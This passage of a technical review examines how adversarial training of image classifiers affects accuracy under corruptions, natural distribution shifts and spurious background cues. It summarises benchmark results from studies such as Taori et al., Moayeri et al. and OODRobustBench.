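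Ford and colleagues had already found the same split between noise and contrast in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019). According to Yin and colleagues, adversarial training in that study improved accuracy on all the noise corruptions and many of the blurs, but cut accuracy on the most severe contrast corruption from 85.66% to 55.29%. The two studies evidently used different networks, since Yin and colleagues' standard model averaged only 82.25% over all five contrast levels. The size of the loss may therefore vary a good deal between networks, but accuracy on contrast corruptions fell in both studies.

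Data augmentation can improve accuracy on corrupted images more than adversarial training does. When Yin and colleagues added random Gaussian noise to the training images, average accuracy was 82.92% on corrupted images and 93.69% on clean ones, although accuracy on the contrast corruption fell to 57.03%. AutoAugment, a learned mixture of ordinary image transformations, reached 86.13% on corrupted images and 96.93% on clean ones. It scored 95.26% on contrast even though they had removed its brightness and contrast operations, because these also appear in the benchmark.

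### Why robustness to attacks helps with noise

The gain on noise follows from the distance to the decision boundary. If the boundary near an image is flat and lies at an ℓ2 distance d, Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every pixel value causes an error with probability Φ(−d/σ), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. This is because the noise moves the image towards or away from the boundary by a random amount that also has standard deviation σ. When σ is 0.1, increasing the distance from 0.1 to 0.2 reduces the error rate from 15.9% to 2.3%. Adversarial training pushes the boundary away from the training images, so it should also reduce errors under noise.

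Real decision boundaries are curved, so the argument is only a guide. But it fits Ford and colleagues' finding that even networks trained on noisy images misclassified some noisy copies of most CIFAR-10 test images, which means the errors don't come from just a few difficult images.

### High and low frequencies

Yin and colleagues use frequency to explain why robust models do worse on fog, which distance from the boundary doesn't explain. Any image is a sum of waves. Low frequencies carry gradual changes, such as a sky fading from blue to white, and high frequencies carry abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, such as grain. Most of the content of natural images is low-frequency. Random noise is spread evenly over all frequencies, so it has far more high-frequency content than a photograph does, and many blurs remove or alter high frequencies. Fog and changes in contrast mostly affect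 low frequencies.

Their hypothesis is that adversarial training makes a model ignore high frequencies and depend more on low ones. They tested it in several ways.

1. They added a single wave of fixed strength to 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images and repeated this for every frequency. The standard model was very sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. The adversarially trained model was much less sensitive to high frequencies but somewhat more sensitive to the lowest.
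2. They added random noise of fixed strength, restricted to a band of frequencies. With only the very lowest frequencies, the standard model had less than half the robust model's error rate. With high frequencies, the robust model did far better.
3. They trained a model without adversarial examples but with a filter that removes high frequencies from every image. Accuracy on Gaussian blur rose from the standard model's 72.73% to 89.29%, while accuracy on fog fell from 89.97% to 81.91% and on contrast from 82.25% to 69.17%.

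The filter experiment is the most persuasive evidence because it reproduces the pattern of gains and losses without any attack. The explanation also agrees with Grabinski and colleagues' finding that confidence separated correct predictions from errors better in standard models than in robust ones when a corruption changed colours or contrast.

PGD spread its perturbations across all frequencies when attacking the standard model, but concentrated them at low frequencies, as in natural images, when attacking the robust model. Yin and colleagues suggest that this may be why the gradients of robust models look meaningful to people. Srinivas and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on the data manifold.

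Frequency alone doesn't explain which corruptions a model can handle. Yin and colleagues trained a model on images with added random noise that matched the strength of fog at every frequency. Accuracy fell from 96.06% to 90.90% on the mildest fog and from 74.29% to 46.26% on the most severe, although the model should have learned to handle fog if only frequency mattered. They suspect that a model can learn to ignore high frequencies without losing much accuracy, because images contain little information there, but can't ignore the low frequencies that carry most of the picture.

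### Corruptions on ImageNet

The robust ImageNet models that Taori and colleagues tested do not show the average gain seen on CIFAR-10. Their corruption score is an average over 38 corruptions, some of which are the same effect with and without image compression.

| Model | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Standard | 76.13% | 41.59% |
| ResNet-50 | Adversarial, ℓ∞, ε = 4/255 | 62.42% | 32.37% |
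| ResNet-50 | Adversarial, ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 | 47.91% | 23.93% |
| ResNet-50 | Adversarial, ℓ2, ε = 3 | 57.90% | 31.83% |
| ShuffleNet V2 (small version) | Standard | 60.55% | 23.58% |
| AlexNet | Standard | 56.52% | 21.55% |

The robust ResNet-50 with ε = 4/255 is about 9 points less accurate on corrupted images than the standard one, so its relative robustness is negative. But it is about 9 points more accurate on them than ShuffleNet, a standard network with nearly the same clean accuracy. A similar comparison puts the ℓ2-robust model 10 points ahead of AlexNet. Comparing against two small networks is a rough substitute for using a fitted line, but the gaps indicate substantial effective robustness. Robust training makes these models less sensitive to corruptions, but the loss of clean accuracy outweighs the benefit.

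Compared with the ℓ∞ models, the ℓ2 model also does better on corrupted images than we would expect from its clean accuracy. Its clean accuracy is 4.5 points lower than that of the ℓ∞ model with ε = 4/255, but its accuracy on corrupted images is nearly the same. This agrees with RobustBench's result on CIFAR-10.

Accuracy on corrupted images depends heavily on the size of the perturbations used in training. Doubling the ℓ∞ limit to 8/255 protects the model against larger attacks but lowers accuracy on corrupted images by another 8 points. Stronger random noise in training also lowers accuracy, as Taori and colleagues found when they tested ResNet-50 models that another team had trained with Gaussian noise. At a standard deviation of 0.25, clean accuracy was 5.4 points lower than without noise and accuracy on corrupted images only 1.1 points lower, but at a standard deviation of 1 the drops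 were 22.6 and 6.8 points. A perturbation limit chosen for resisting attacks may therefore be too large for corruptions, and the best limit for corruptions has to be found separately. Kireev and colleagues take up this problem in *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021).

### Natural shifts

For natural shifts, the result depends strongly on what has changed. Across Taori and colleagues' non-standard models, effective robustness to attacks is almost uncorrelated with effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (−0.05). Excluding models also trained on random noise, the adversarially trained networks with more than 60% clean accuracy have an effective robustness on ImageNetV2 between −0.11 and +0.58 points. Standard networks deviate by as much from the line fitted to them, and the standard ResNet-50 is at −0.77. The robust ResNet-50 with ε = 8/255 reaches +1.35,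 but its clean accuracy is lower than AlexNet's, in a range with few standard models to fit the line to.

Results differ for video, which Taori and colleagues tested with two sets of frames in which neighbouring frames look almost the same to a person. A model gets credit only if it correctly classifies a chosen frame and all its close neighbours, up to 20 of them. This is the closest natural equivalent to an attack, because the score depends on the worst of many small changes. Robust versions of ResNet-50 had an average effective robustness of 4.3 points on one set and 3.9 on the other. Their average relative robustness was −8.5 and −0.7, so the standard ResNet-50 usually still scored higher. A smooth model's predictions change less often from frame to frame, but it also misclassifies the chosen frame more often.

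Robust models show the clearest benefit on drawings and other renditions. An adversarially trained model by Xie and colleagues had an effective robustness of 22.7 points on ImageNet-R and a relative robustness of 5.7, the latter meaning that it was more accurate on those images than its standard counterpart. The model also includes blocks that remove noise from its internal features, so adversarial training may not account for the whole gain. Several other robust models also had positive effective and relative robustness on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch.

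Taori and colleagues do not explain why robustness helps here. The frequency results suggest that it helps because robust models depend less on fine texture, and a sketch keeps an object's outline but loses most of that texture. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) offer some support in *EasyRobust*, a software toolkit for training and testing robust models. They visualized the first-layer filters of a standard and a robust ResNet-50 and found that the robust model's filters largely suppress fine detail. They conclude that robust models focus on structure and shape, although filters from a single layer are weak evidence for that.

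Across all the natural shifts, Taori and colleagues found that only training on much larger and more varied datasets helped repeatedly, and even this helped unevenly. For example, a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images had an effective robustness of −0.23 points on ImageNetV2.

### Adversarial examples as extra training data

If the loss of clean accuracy cancels the benefit, a method that avoids the loss should do better. Xie and colleagues designed AdvProp for this purpose in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (2020). It trains on clean and attacked images together, with separate normalisation layers for each but all other weights shared. Normalisation layers use the signal's mean and variance over a batch. These statistics differ between clean and attacked images, so mixing the two can reduce accuracy on clean images.

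Taori and colleagues' results include EfficientNets of several sizes with and without AdvProp, all trained with AutoAugment. Of the four below, B1 is the smallest and B7 is the largest.

| Network | Clean accuracy, without → with AdvProp | Accuracy on corrupted images, without → with AdvProp |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B1 | 78.72% → 78.54% | 51.19% → 53.70% |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 81.05% → 81.09% | 55.50% → 60.60% |
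| EfficientNet-B5 | 83.63% → 84.30% | 62.30% → 67.76% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 84.33% → 85.09% | 62.77% → 68.92% |

AdvProp improves accuracy on corrupted images at every network size, by up to 6 points, and makes the larger networks slightly more accurate on clean images. An AdvProp model reached 57.8% accuracy on ImageNet-R, the highest of any model trained without extra data. The effect on ImageNetV2 is small, where AdvProp raises EfficientNet-B7's effective robustness from 0.32 to 0.66 points.

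These networks are not robust models in the usual sense. AdvProp raised B5's average accuracy under four PGD attacks from 32.43% to 50.17%, but two of the attacks were very weak, and the strongest ℓ∞ attack was limited to 2/255, half the usual limit for ImageNet. AdvProp trades most of the protection against attackers for better accuracy on other images.

AdvProp looks less impressive on a ResNet-50 in Mao and colleagues' 2025 results. In the table below, AugMix and PRIME train on transformed images without adversarial attacks. Discrete adversarial training attacks a coded version of the image instead of its pixels. WiSE-FT fine-tunes CLIP on ImageNet and averages the weights from before and after fine-tuning. The ImageNet-C figures are mean corruption error (mCE), so lower is better.

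| Method | Network | Clean | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-C (mCE) | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvProp, original weights | ResNet-50 | 77.04% | 65.27% | 70.81 | 40.13% | 25.95% |
| AdvProp, retrained | ResNet-50 | 76.64% | 64.35% | 77.64 | 37.43% | 24.71% |
| AugMix | ResNet-50 | 77.81% | 65.60% | 64.14 | 43.34% | 29.81% |
| PRIME | ResNet-50 | 76.64% | 64.37% | 57.62 | 41.95% | 29.63% |
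| Discrete adversarial training | ViT-B/16 | 81.38% | 69.99% | 45.59 | 49.64% | 36.46% |
| WiSE-FT | ViT-B/16 | 81.9% | 73.5% | — | 79.1% | 53.6% |

Both AdvProp models do worse than AugMix on every measure. The original weights and Mao and colleagues' own training run differ by 7 points in mCE, which shows how much the results depend on training details. The table has no standard ResNet-50, so it doesn't show how much AdvProp gains over standard training.

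The last two rows use the same architecture and have almost the same clean accuracy, but WiSE-FT is 29 points more accurate on ImageNet-R. This is consistent with Taori and colleagues' finding that varied training data helps most. Their caveat also applies, because a huge collection of web images may already include many drawings and cartoons, which would make ImageNet-R less of a shift for the model.

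Conventional adversarial training on ImageNet has also improved since Taori and colleagues' study. Mao and colleagues trained a Swin-B transformer to 75.05% clean and 47.42% robust accuracy. Its clean accuracy is only about one percentage point below the standard ResNet-50's. *EasyRobust* reports only these two figures for the model, so it is unclear whether it resists noise and drawings as the older models do, or whether it still performs unusually badly on fog and low contrast.

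## Does adversarial training make a model rely more on misleading cues?

A spurious cue is a feature that correlates with the label in the training data but does not determine it. For example, some models that detect pneumonia in X-rays have relied on marks specific to one hospital and then done poorly at others. Noise and blur don't change how well a background predicts the object in front of it, because they affect both alike, but other distribution shifts do.

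ResNets trained against ℓ2 attacks usually rely on backgrounds more than standard ResNets do. The evidence on ℓ∞ training is mixed, and a 2025 comparison of eleven pairs of models found almost no difference. In theory, the effect depends on which features an attacker can change most easily.

### Birds on the wrong background

The best-known test is Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto landscapes from another dataset. The model has to tell landbirds from waterbirds. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) reports that the training set is 73% landbirds on land, 22% waterbirds on water, 4% landbirds on water and 1% waterbirds on land. The last group has only 56 images.

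A model that used only the background would be right on 95% of the training images. In the test set, half the birds are on the wrong background, so the same model would do no better than chance. *HSFM* (2026) explains that standard training tends to produce a model that relies on the background, so researchers report accuracy separately for each group, especially the group with the lowest accuracy.

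(Work on spurious cues often uses "adversarial training" in a different sense. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), it typically means training a network's features so that a second network cannot predict the cue from them. No one perturbs the images.)

### How an attacker can make the background more useful

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, argue that defending a model against attacks can make it rely more on spurious cues. If a model classifies a bird image using only the bird, an attacker can concentrate the whole perturbation there. The background is normally a less reliable cue, but this attack leaves it unchanged. If the model uses both, the attacker has to divide the perturbation between them.

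They prove a version of this for linear regression. The model predicts a number Y from features X with weights θ, and Y depends only on the core features. The spurious features are correlated with the core ones but add no further information about Y, so ordinary training with enough data gives them no weight. The attack changes this in three steps.

1. With a limit of ε, the attacker can always increase the size of the error by ε‖θ‖_q. Here ‖θ‖_q is a measure of the size of the weights that depends on the threat model.
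2. The squared error under attack is therefore (|Y − X·θ| + ε‖θ‖_q)².
3. If the features and noise are Gaussian, the average of this is s² + 2√(2/π) · ε · s · ‖θ‖_q + ε²‖θ‖_q², where s² is the mean squared error without an attack.

Training must now keep both the error and the weights small. As ε grows, the size of the weights matters more, and it can be better to accept a somewhat larger error in order to spread the weight over more features.

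Whether spreading helps depends on the threat model. An ℓ1 limit restricts the sum of the absolute changes, and ‖θ‖_q is then the largest absolute weight. Under an ℓ2 limit, it is the Euclidean length of the weight vector, and under an ℓ∞ limit, it is the sum of the absolute weights. Suppose the bird and the background always have the same value, so that weights of 1 and 0 give the same predictions as 0.5 and 0.5. The table shows how far an attacker with ε = 1 can move the prediction.

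| Weight on bird, weight on background | ℓ1 attack | ℓ2 attack | ℓ∞ attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 1 |
| 0.5 and 0.17, with background values three times as large | 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.67 |

Sharing the weight among features helps against ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks. It doesn't help against the ℓ∞ attack in the second row, because an ℓ∞ attacker can change every feature by the full ε at once. In the third row, the background has larger values, so it needs less weight to have the same influence, and a perturbation of fixed size changes its contribution to the output less.

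Moayeri and colleagues state that training against ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks increases reliance on spurious features, while ℓ∞ training does so only when the spurious features have a larger scale than the core ones. In simulations with two core and three spurious features, the spurious features' share of the squared weights rose with ε under ℓ1 and ℓ2. Under ℓ∞, it rose only after the researchers scaled up the spurious features. When they then broke the spurious correlation, models that used all the features lost more accuracy than models restricted to the core ones.

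The proof assumes that core and spurious features occupy separate parts of the input. This holds, for example, when the core feature is a bird and the spurious feature is its background, but not when the spurious feature is the bird's colour. The proof also applies to the ideal result of training with unlimited data.

A spurious cue can make a standard model harder to attack. Moayeri and colleagues tinted CIFAR-10 images so that five of the classes were usually redder and the other five usually greener, then trained ResNet-18 models without any defence. Accuracy under attack rose as the link between tint and class grew stronger, provided the link also held in the test images. The gain in accuracy under attack was up to four times the gain on clean images. The tint added 0.25 to one colour channel, about eight times the usual ℓ∞ limit for CIFAR-10, so an attack within that limit could not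 remove it.

### Tests on robust ImageNet models

To see whether real networks behave like the linear model, they compared 20 robust ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 models with standard models of the same architecture. Ten of the robust models were trained against ℓ2 attacks and ten against ℓ∞ attacks, with five attack strengths for each type.

One of their tests uses ImageNet-9, a dataset from *Noise or Signal* (2020) that groups ImageNet images into nine broad classes. One version puts each object on a background from another image of its own class, and the other uses a background from a random class. The background gap is the difference in accuracy between the two versions. For Waterbirds, they froze each network, trained a new final layer on the biased training set, and compared accuracy on matching and mismatched backgrounds.

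Two further tests add noise to either the object or its surroundings and compare how much accuracy drops in each case. They use RIVAL10, which has ten broad classes, and Salient ImageNet-1M, which keeps all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

| Test | ℓ2-robust models | ℓ∞-robust models |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-9: larger background gap than the standard model | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Waterbirds: larger gap than the standard model | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
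| RIVAL10: relative sensitivity to the object | lower | lower |
| Salient ImageNet-1M: relative sensitivity to the core region | lower | not consistently lower |

Some of the effects are large. With random backgrounds on ImageNet-9, the standard ResNet-50 lost 9.7% of its accuracy, and the ℓ2-robust one with ε = 5 lost 18.9%. The gaps in both background tests also grew almost steadily with the perturbation limit used in training. On these tests, robust models relied more on backgrounds than standard ones did, and those trained with larger limits generally relied on them more.

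The ℓ∞ results are split almost evenly. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that backgrounds have a smaller scale when there are 1,000 classes, because a smaller change is enough to make a background typical of some other class. This would explain the difference between the two noise tests, but they did not measure that scale. On a wider network, some ℓ∞-robust models relied on backgrounds less than the standard model did, and Moayeri and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't explain this.

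Low clean accuracy is a possible confounder. The ResNet-50 with ε = 5 has a clean accuracy of 56.13%, compared with 75.80% for the standard one, and less accurate models tend to rely more on backgrounds even without adversarial training. An earlier study largely avoids this problem. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, trained a new final layer for the ten RIVAL10 classes on each network, after which every model was at least 90% accurate. They then calculated relative foreground sensitivity (RFS):

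RFS = (a_bg − a_fg) / (2 · min(ā, 1 − ā))

Here a_bg is the accuracy with noise on the background, a_fg is the accuracy with noise on the object, and ā is their average. A model that scores 80% and 60% has an RFS of 0.33, and one that scores 72% and 68% has an RFS of 0.07. Dividing by the largest possible gap makes it possible to compare models with different overall resistance to noise.

Robust ResNets, all trained against ℓ2 attacks, had the lowest RFS of any group, far below standard ResNets. They were also among the models that lost the most accuracy when the background was plain grey. But the strength of adversarial training made little difference to RFS, unlike in the later study. Heat maps of the image regions that most influenced each prediction did not show the effect, since they overlapped with the object about equally for all the models.

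Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi also tested models on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects in people's homes. Robust models kept a smaller fraction of their ImageNet accuracy than standard models did on ObjectNet, but about the same fraction on corrupted images. Moayeri and colleagues take this as evidence that robust models do worse specifically when spurious correlations break. This evidence is weaker than the background tests because ObjectNet also changes the viewpoint and rotation of objects. The fraction of accuracy a model keeps can also depend on its clean accuracy, as it did for the standard networks that Taori and colleagues tested on corrupted images.

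### Backgrounds and textures in newer models

The broadest recent test did not confirm that adversarial training makes models rely more on backgrounds. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 adversarially trained ImageNet models with their standard counterparts. It measured object focus based on how much accuracy falls when the background comes from another class. Object focus averaged 0.93 for the robust models and 0.94 for the standard ones, a difference that was not statistically significant.

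The choice of models may account for the disagreement. The robust models in this comparison were 8 points less accurate than the standard ones on clean images, while the ResNet-50 that lost the most on ImageNet-9 was about 20 points less accurate. An average over 11 pairs could also hide opposite effects of ℓ2 and ℓ∞ training. *Corner Cases* (2025) cites earlier work that found that reliance on spurious features depends more on the training data than on the training method. If so, a small average difference would not be surprising.

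Adversarial training had a much larger effect on texture. Hesse and colleagues showed the models images with conflicting cues, such as the shape of a cat with the skin of an elephant. Of the images classified by either shape or texture, the robust models classified 72% by shape, and the standard models 29%. This fits the same mechanism, because small pixel changes can disrupt fine texture much more easily than an outline or a whole landscape. So adversarial training may reduce reliance on one misleading cue while increasing reliance on another.

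The backgrounds that mislead robust models also mislead standard models. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) used a robust ImageNet model to find spurious features, such as bird feeders for the class "hummingbird", and collected real photographs that showed the feature without the object. Standard models made the same mistakes on these photographs.

### A model with two features

In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) study the question with a simpler classifier that makes the effect on each group explicit. Each example has a label of +1 or −1 and two features, both drawn from Gaussian distributions. The core feature is always centred on the side of the correct label. The spurious feature is centred on that side with probability ζ and otherwise on the wrong side.

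The separability of the core feature, m₁, and that of the spurious feature, m₂, describe how easily each one's two clusters can be told apart. For a single number with mean ±μ and variance σ², the separability is μ²/σ². If the best linear classifier gives the spurious feature a relative weight of τ, its accuracy on a group is

accuracy = Φ( (m₁ ± τm₂) / √(m₁ + τ²m₂) )

The sign is plus for the majority, where the cue agrees with the label, and minus for the minority. Φ is again the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With m₁ = m₂ = 1, the formula gives these accuracies.

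| τ | Majority | Minority | Average, 95% majority | Average, equal groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 0.5 | 91.0% | 67.3% | 89.8% | 79.1% |
| 0.8 | 92.0% | 56.2% | 90.2% | 74.1% |

Increasing τ from 0.5 to 0.8 raises accuracy by one point for the majority and lowers it by 11 points for the minority. A developer whose test data had the same bias as the training data would see average accuracy rise slightly and have no reason to suspect a problem.

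Adversarial training is hard to analyse because the perturbations change with the model at every step. Wang and colleagues instead train a classifier on clean data, perturb all the data once against that classifier, and train a second classifier on the perturbed data. They then compare the two classifiers on balanced data.

Adversarial training with either ℓ2 or ℓ∞ perturbations reduces accuracy on balanced data when the spurious feature is strongly correlated with the label and easier to separate than the core feature, as Moayeri and colleagues would predict. But training with ℓ∞ perturbations reduces reliance on the spurious feature when the correlation is moderate, and it can do so when the correlation is strong if the core feature is easier to separate. Training with ℓ2 perturbations showed no consistent improvement.

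A rough calculation suggests why. Suppose both features have means of ±1 and the cue agrees with the label 75% of the time. On average, the core feature points towards the correct label by 1 and the cue by only 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. An ℓ∞ perturbation of 0.1 takes 0.1 from each, which is 10% of the core signal but 20% of the cue's, so the second classifier should rely less on the cue. If the cue agrees 95% of the time, its average is 0.9 and the two losses are almost equal. If the cue also has means of ±2, its average is 1.8 and it loses only 6%, so it becomes more useful relative to the core feature. An ℓ2 attack concentrates on the feature with more weight, often the core one, which removes the core feature's advantage.

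This may be why some of Moayeri and colleagues' ℓ∞-robust networks relied less on backgrounds, but nobody has tested that explanation on images, and separability is hard to measure in real photographs. Wang and colleagues' experiments use linear classifiers and artificial data with two features. Adversarial training with new perturbations at every step produced the same pattern, which supports the two-stage simplification in this setting only. Their calculations hold the variance fixed while moving the means apart, so a more separable feature also takes a larger perturbation to disturb. The results therefore don't show how much of the effect comes from separability and how much from scale.

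### Training against the cue itself

If a model's reliance on a cue depends on whether the attacker can change it, attacking only the background during training should make the model rely more on the object. *Localized Adversarial Training for Increased Accuracy and Robustness in Image Classification* (2019) reports that models focused more on the foreground and became more accurate when images with adversarial backgrounds were added to the training set.

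Methods designed to reduce reliance on spurious cues do not need adversarial attacks. Group DRO, which trains for the group with the highest loss, reaches 91.4% accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group, according to *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025). It requires a group label for each training image. Just Train Twice, which doesn't require group labels for the training images, reaches 86.7%.

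Training a new final layer can be enough to overcome a misleading cue. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) took a standard ResNet-50 that had never trained on Waterbirds, fitted only the last layer on the validation images with a method that counters the background cue, and got 88.2% accuracy on the worst group. The network's features therefore already contained enough information to classify the birds this well. The Waterbirds gaps in robust models could also come partly from a final layer trained on biased data. Fitting that layer on balanced data would show how much of the problem lies in the robust features.

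## Does adversarial robustness survive a change of data or attack?

Adversarially robust models keep some of their robustness when the data or the attack changes, but they lose a lot of it. A deployed model may face attacks on data unlike its training data, such as photographs taken in fog, or attacks of a kind it was not trained against. On CIFAR-10, ℓ∞-robust models lose an average of about 18 percentage points of robust accuracy under either change. Standard models have almost no robustness to begin with, so nearly all the evidence compares robust models with each other.

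### Attacking shifted images

In 2021, Croce and colleagues attacked their models on CIFAR-10.1, CINIC-10 and CIFAR-10-C. Models with higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 also had higher robust accuracy on these datasets, and the researchers concluded that robustness is maintained under distribution shift. But this correlation only shows that the models keep roughly the same ranking, not how much robustness each one loses.

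*OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) measured how much adversarial robustness models lose when the data or attack changes. It ran 60,700 evaluations on 706 models, whereas the earlier test covered 39 ResNets and WideResNets. The team took 187 of the models from RobustBench or other published work and trained the rest. The 23 data shifts are the 15 usual corruptions, four natural shifts for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet. One of the natural shifts, CIFAR10-R, consists of drawings and other renditions from ImageNet-R, shrunk to CIFAR-10 size. In the data-shift tests, the attacker may alter the already shifted image within the limit used in training. Six other tests keep the original images but use attacks that the models were not trained against.

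AutoAttack would have been too slow for 80 runs per model, so the evaluation used MM5, which is about 32 times faster. On the original test images, the two attacks' results differed by 0.16 points on average. These are the average losses of robust accuracy, in percentage points.

| Models | Shifted data | Unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 18 | 18 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 20 | 42 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 27 | 22 |

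For the ℓ∞ models on CIFAR-10, robustness fell most on CIFAR10-R (38 points), low contrast (32) and fog (30). It fell by only 8 to 12 points under noise. Clean accuracy follows a similar pattern, since adversarial training improves it under noise and reduces it under fog and low contrast.

Robust accuracy can fall under distribution shift because the model misclassifies more images before any attack, or because its correct predictions become easier to change. Both happened to the most robust CIFAR-10 model in the study, a WideResNet-70-16. Its clean accuracy fell from 93.2% to 76.0% and its robust accuracy from 70.7% to 44.4%. The attack left 76% of its correct predictions unchanged on the original images, compared with 58% on the shifted ones. If that share had stayed at 76%, robust accuracy on the shifted images would have been about 58%, so lower clean accuracy explains roughly half of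 the loss. By the same calculation, lower clean accuracy explains about 25 of the 36 points lost by the best ImageNet model, a Swin-L whose robust accuracy fell from 59.82% to 23.59%.

A few models did far worse than average on noise. One by Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli lost 46 points of robust accuracy under Gaussian noise, compared with an average loss of 9. Three other models trained with the same method did not have this problem, so the method is probably not the cause. Models trained with AutoAugment also consistently had unusually large losses, even though this augmentation gave Yin and colleagues' standard model high accuracy on corrupted images. A technique that helps on corrupted images can therefore fail when an attacker also perturbs them.

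### Why a strong correlation allows a large loss

For most data shifts, Li and colleagues found that a straight line predicts a model's robust accuracy on shifted images very well from its robust accuracy on the original ones. The R² was above 0.9, meaning that the line explains more than 90% of the variation between models. Their results for individual ℓ∞ models on CIFAR-10 imply that the line for the average data shift is approximately

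robust accuracy on shifted data = 0.71 × (robust accuracy on original data) − 5.3

Four hypothetical models that lie exactly on this line would have the following results.

| Original data | Shifted data | Loss in points | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 23.1% | 16.9 | 58% |
| 50% | 30.2% | 19.8 | 60% |
| 60% | 37.3% | 22.7 | 62% |
| 70% | 44.4% | 25.6 | 63% |

The correlation here is perfect, yet every model loses more than a third of its robustness. A high R² means only that the results lie close to some line. Robustness is fully preserved only if that line is the one where both accuracies are equal.

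Li and colleagues observe that more robust models lose more points, and describe this as diminishing returns. On a straight line, however, the returns are low but constant, because each extra point on the original data adds 0.71 points on shifted data. More robust models also don't necessarily keep a smaller share of their robustness. Averaged over data shifts and unforeseen attacks, the top CIFAR-10 model went from 70.7% to 40.1% and a much weaker one from 43.3% to 25.0%, so both kept between 56% and 58%.

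The line is less reliable for renditions, noise, fog and contrast, especially when the weaker models are left out, so anyone choosing among the best models for use in fog should test them on foggy images.

Testing robustness on shifted data normally requires labelled images, but it may be possible without them. Li and colleagues measured how often pairs of robust models make the same prediction on attacked images, which requires no labels for the shifted data. Agreement on the original images closely predicted agreement on shifted ones, with an R² of 0.99 for CIFAR-10.1 and 0.95 for impulse noise. Earlier work used the same relationship to estimate clean accuracy without labels, and Li and colleagues conclude that it should work for robust accuracy too.

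### The predicted ceiling

Extending each line to 100% robust accuracy on the original images estimates the most that current methods could achieve. Under data shift, this ceiling is 66% for ℓ∞ models and 71% for ℓ2 models on CIFAR-10, and 43% for models on ImageNet. Under unforeseen attacks, it is 52%, 35% and 52%, respectively. Some individual shifts are much worse. Under fog on ImageNet, robust accuracy rises by only about one point for every ten points gained on the original images. Li and colleagues conclude that further improving robustness on the original images is unlikely to produce high robustness under shift.

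The ceiling depends heavily on fitting a line to raw percentages. Taori and colleagues fitted theirs to log odds, where any rising line reaches 100% on both axes, so there would be no ceiling. A log-odds line that matches the CIFAR-10 line at 50% and 70% stays within a percentage point of it between those values, but at 99% it predicts about 92% on shifted data instead of 65%. We can't tell from existing models which line is right, because none comes close to 99%.

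The choice of line makes little difference for models likely to appear soon. The benchmark only covers models from 2023 or earlier, so it omits the current RobustBench leader, which has 73.71% robust accuracy. Both lines predict that this model would have 47% or 48% robust accuracy on shifted data.

### New hospitals, cameras and styles

Most of these models were trained on data from one source. In *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022) trained models on several sources and tested them on an unseen one. They started from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and gave clean and attacked images equal weight in training. They limited ℓ∞ perturbations to 2/255, a quarter of the usual limit for CIFAR-10. The table compares results on the training sources with results on the unseen source. Robust accuracy was measured with AutoAttack,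 and the last column divides it by clean accuracy.

| Dataset and what changes | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Correct answers that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS: photos, art, cartoons, sketches | 92.83% → 75.29% | 76.00% → 56.69% | 82% → 75% |
| OfficeHome: style of picture | 72.04% → 52.19% | 52.32% → 34.03% | 73% → 65% |
| VLCS: collection of photos | 79.70% → 69.15% | 58.76% → 47.12% | 74% → 68% |
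| TerraIncognita: location of a wildlife camera | 71.62% → 27.53% | 52.85% → 3.96% | 74% → 14% |
| CAMELYON17: hospital supplying tissue images | 95.31% → 91.41% | 83.33% → 61.04% | 87% → 67% |

On the first three datasets, most of the loss comes from lower clean accuracy. Robustness almost disappears at new camera locations. The hospital result is more worrying in practice. Clean accuracy falls by only 4 points while robust accuracy falls by 22, so a hospital that checked only clean accuracy would have little reason to suspect a problem. Still, the robust models do far better than standard ones, whose robust accuracy on unseen sources was below 1% on every dataset.

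Alhamoud and colleagues also trained models with TRADES, and these were more robust on both familiar and unseen sources in all five datasets. This supports the view that more robust models stay more robust after a shift, but only when comparing models within the same dataset. The OfficeHome and TerraIncognita models in the table have almost the same robust accuracy before the shift but differ by 30 points after it.

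They repeated the test with randomised smoothing, which gives a guarantee. The method classifies many copies of an image with different random noise and averages the results. If the noise has standard deviation σ, and the two most likely classes have average probabilities p_A and p_B, no ℓ2 change smaller than R can alter the prediction:

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With σ = 0.5, probabilities of 90% and 10% give a guaranteed radius of 0.64, while 80% and 20% give 0.42. A shift that lowers the model's confidence on noisy images therefore shrinks the guaranteed radius.

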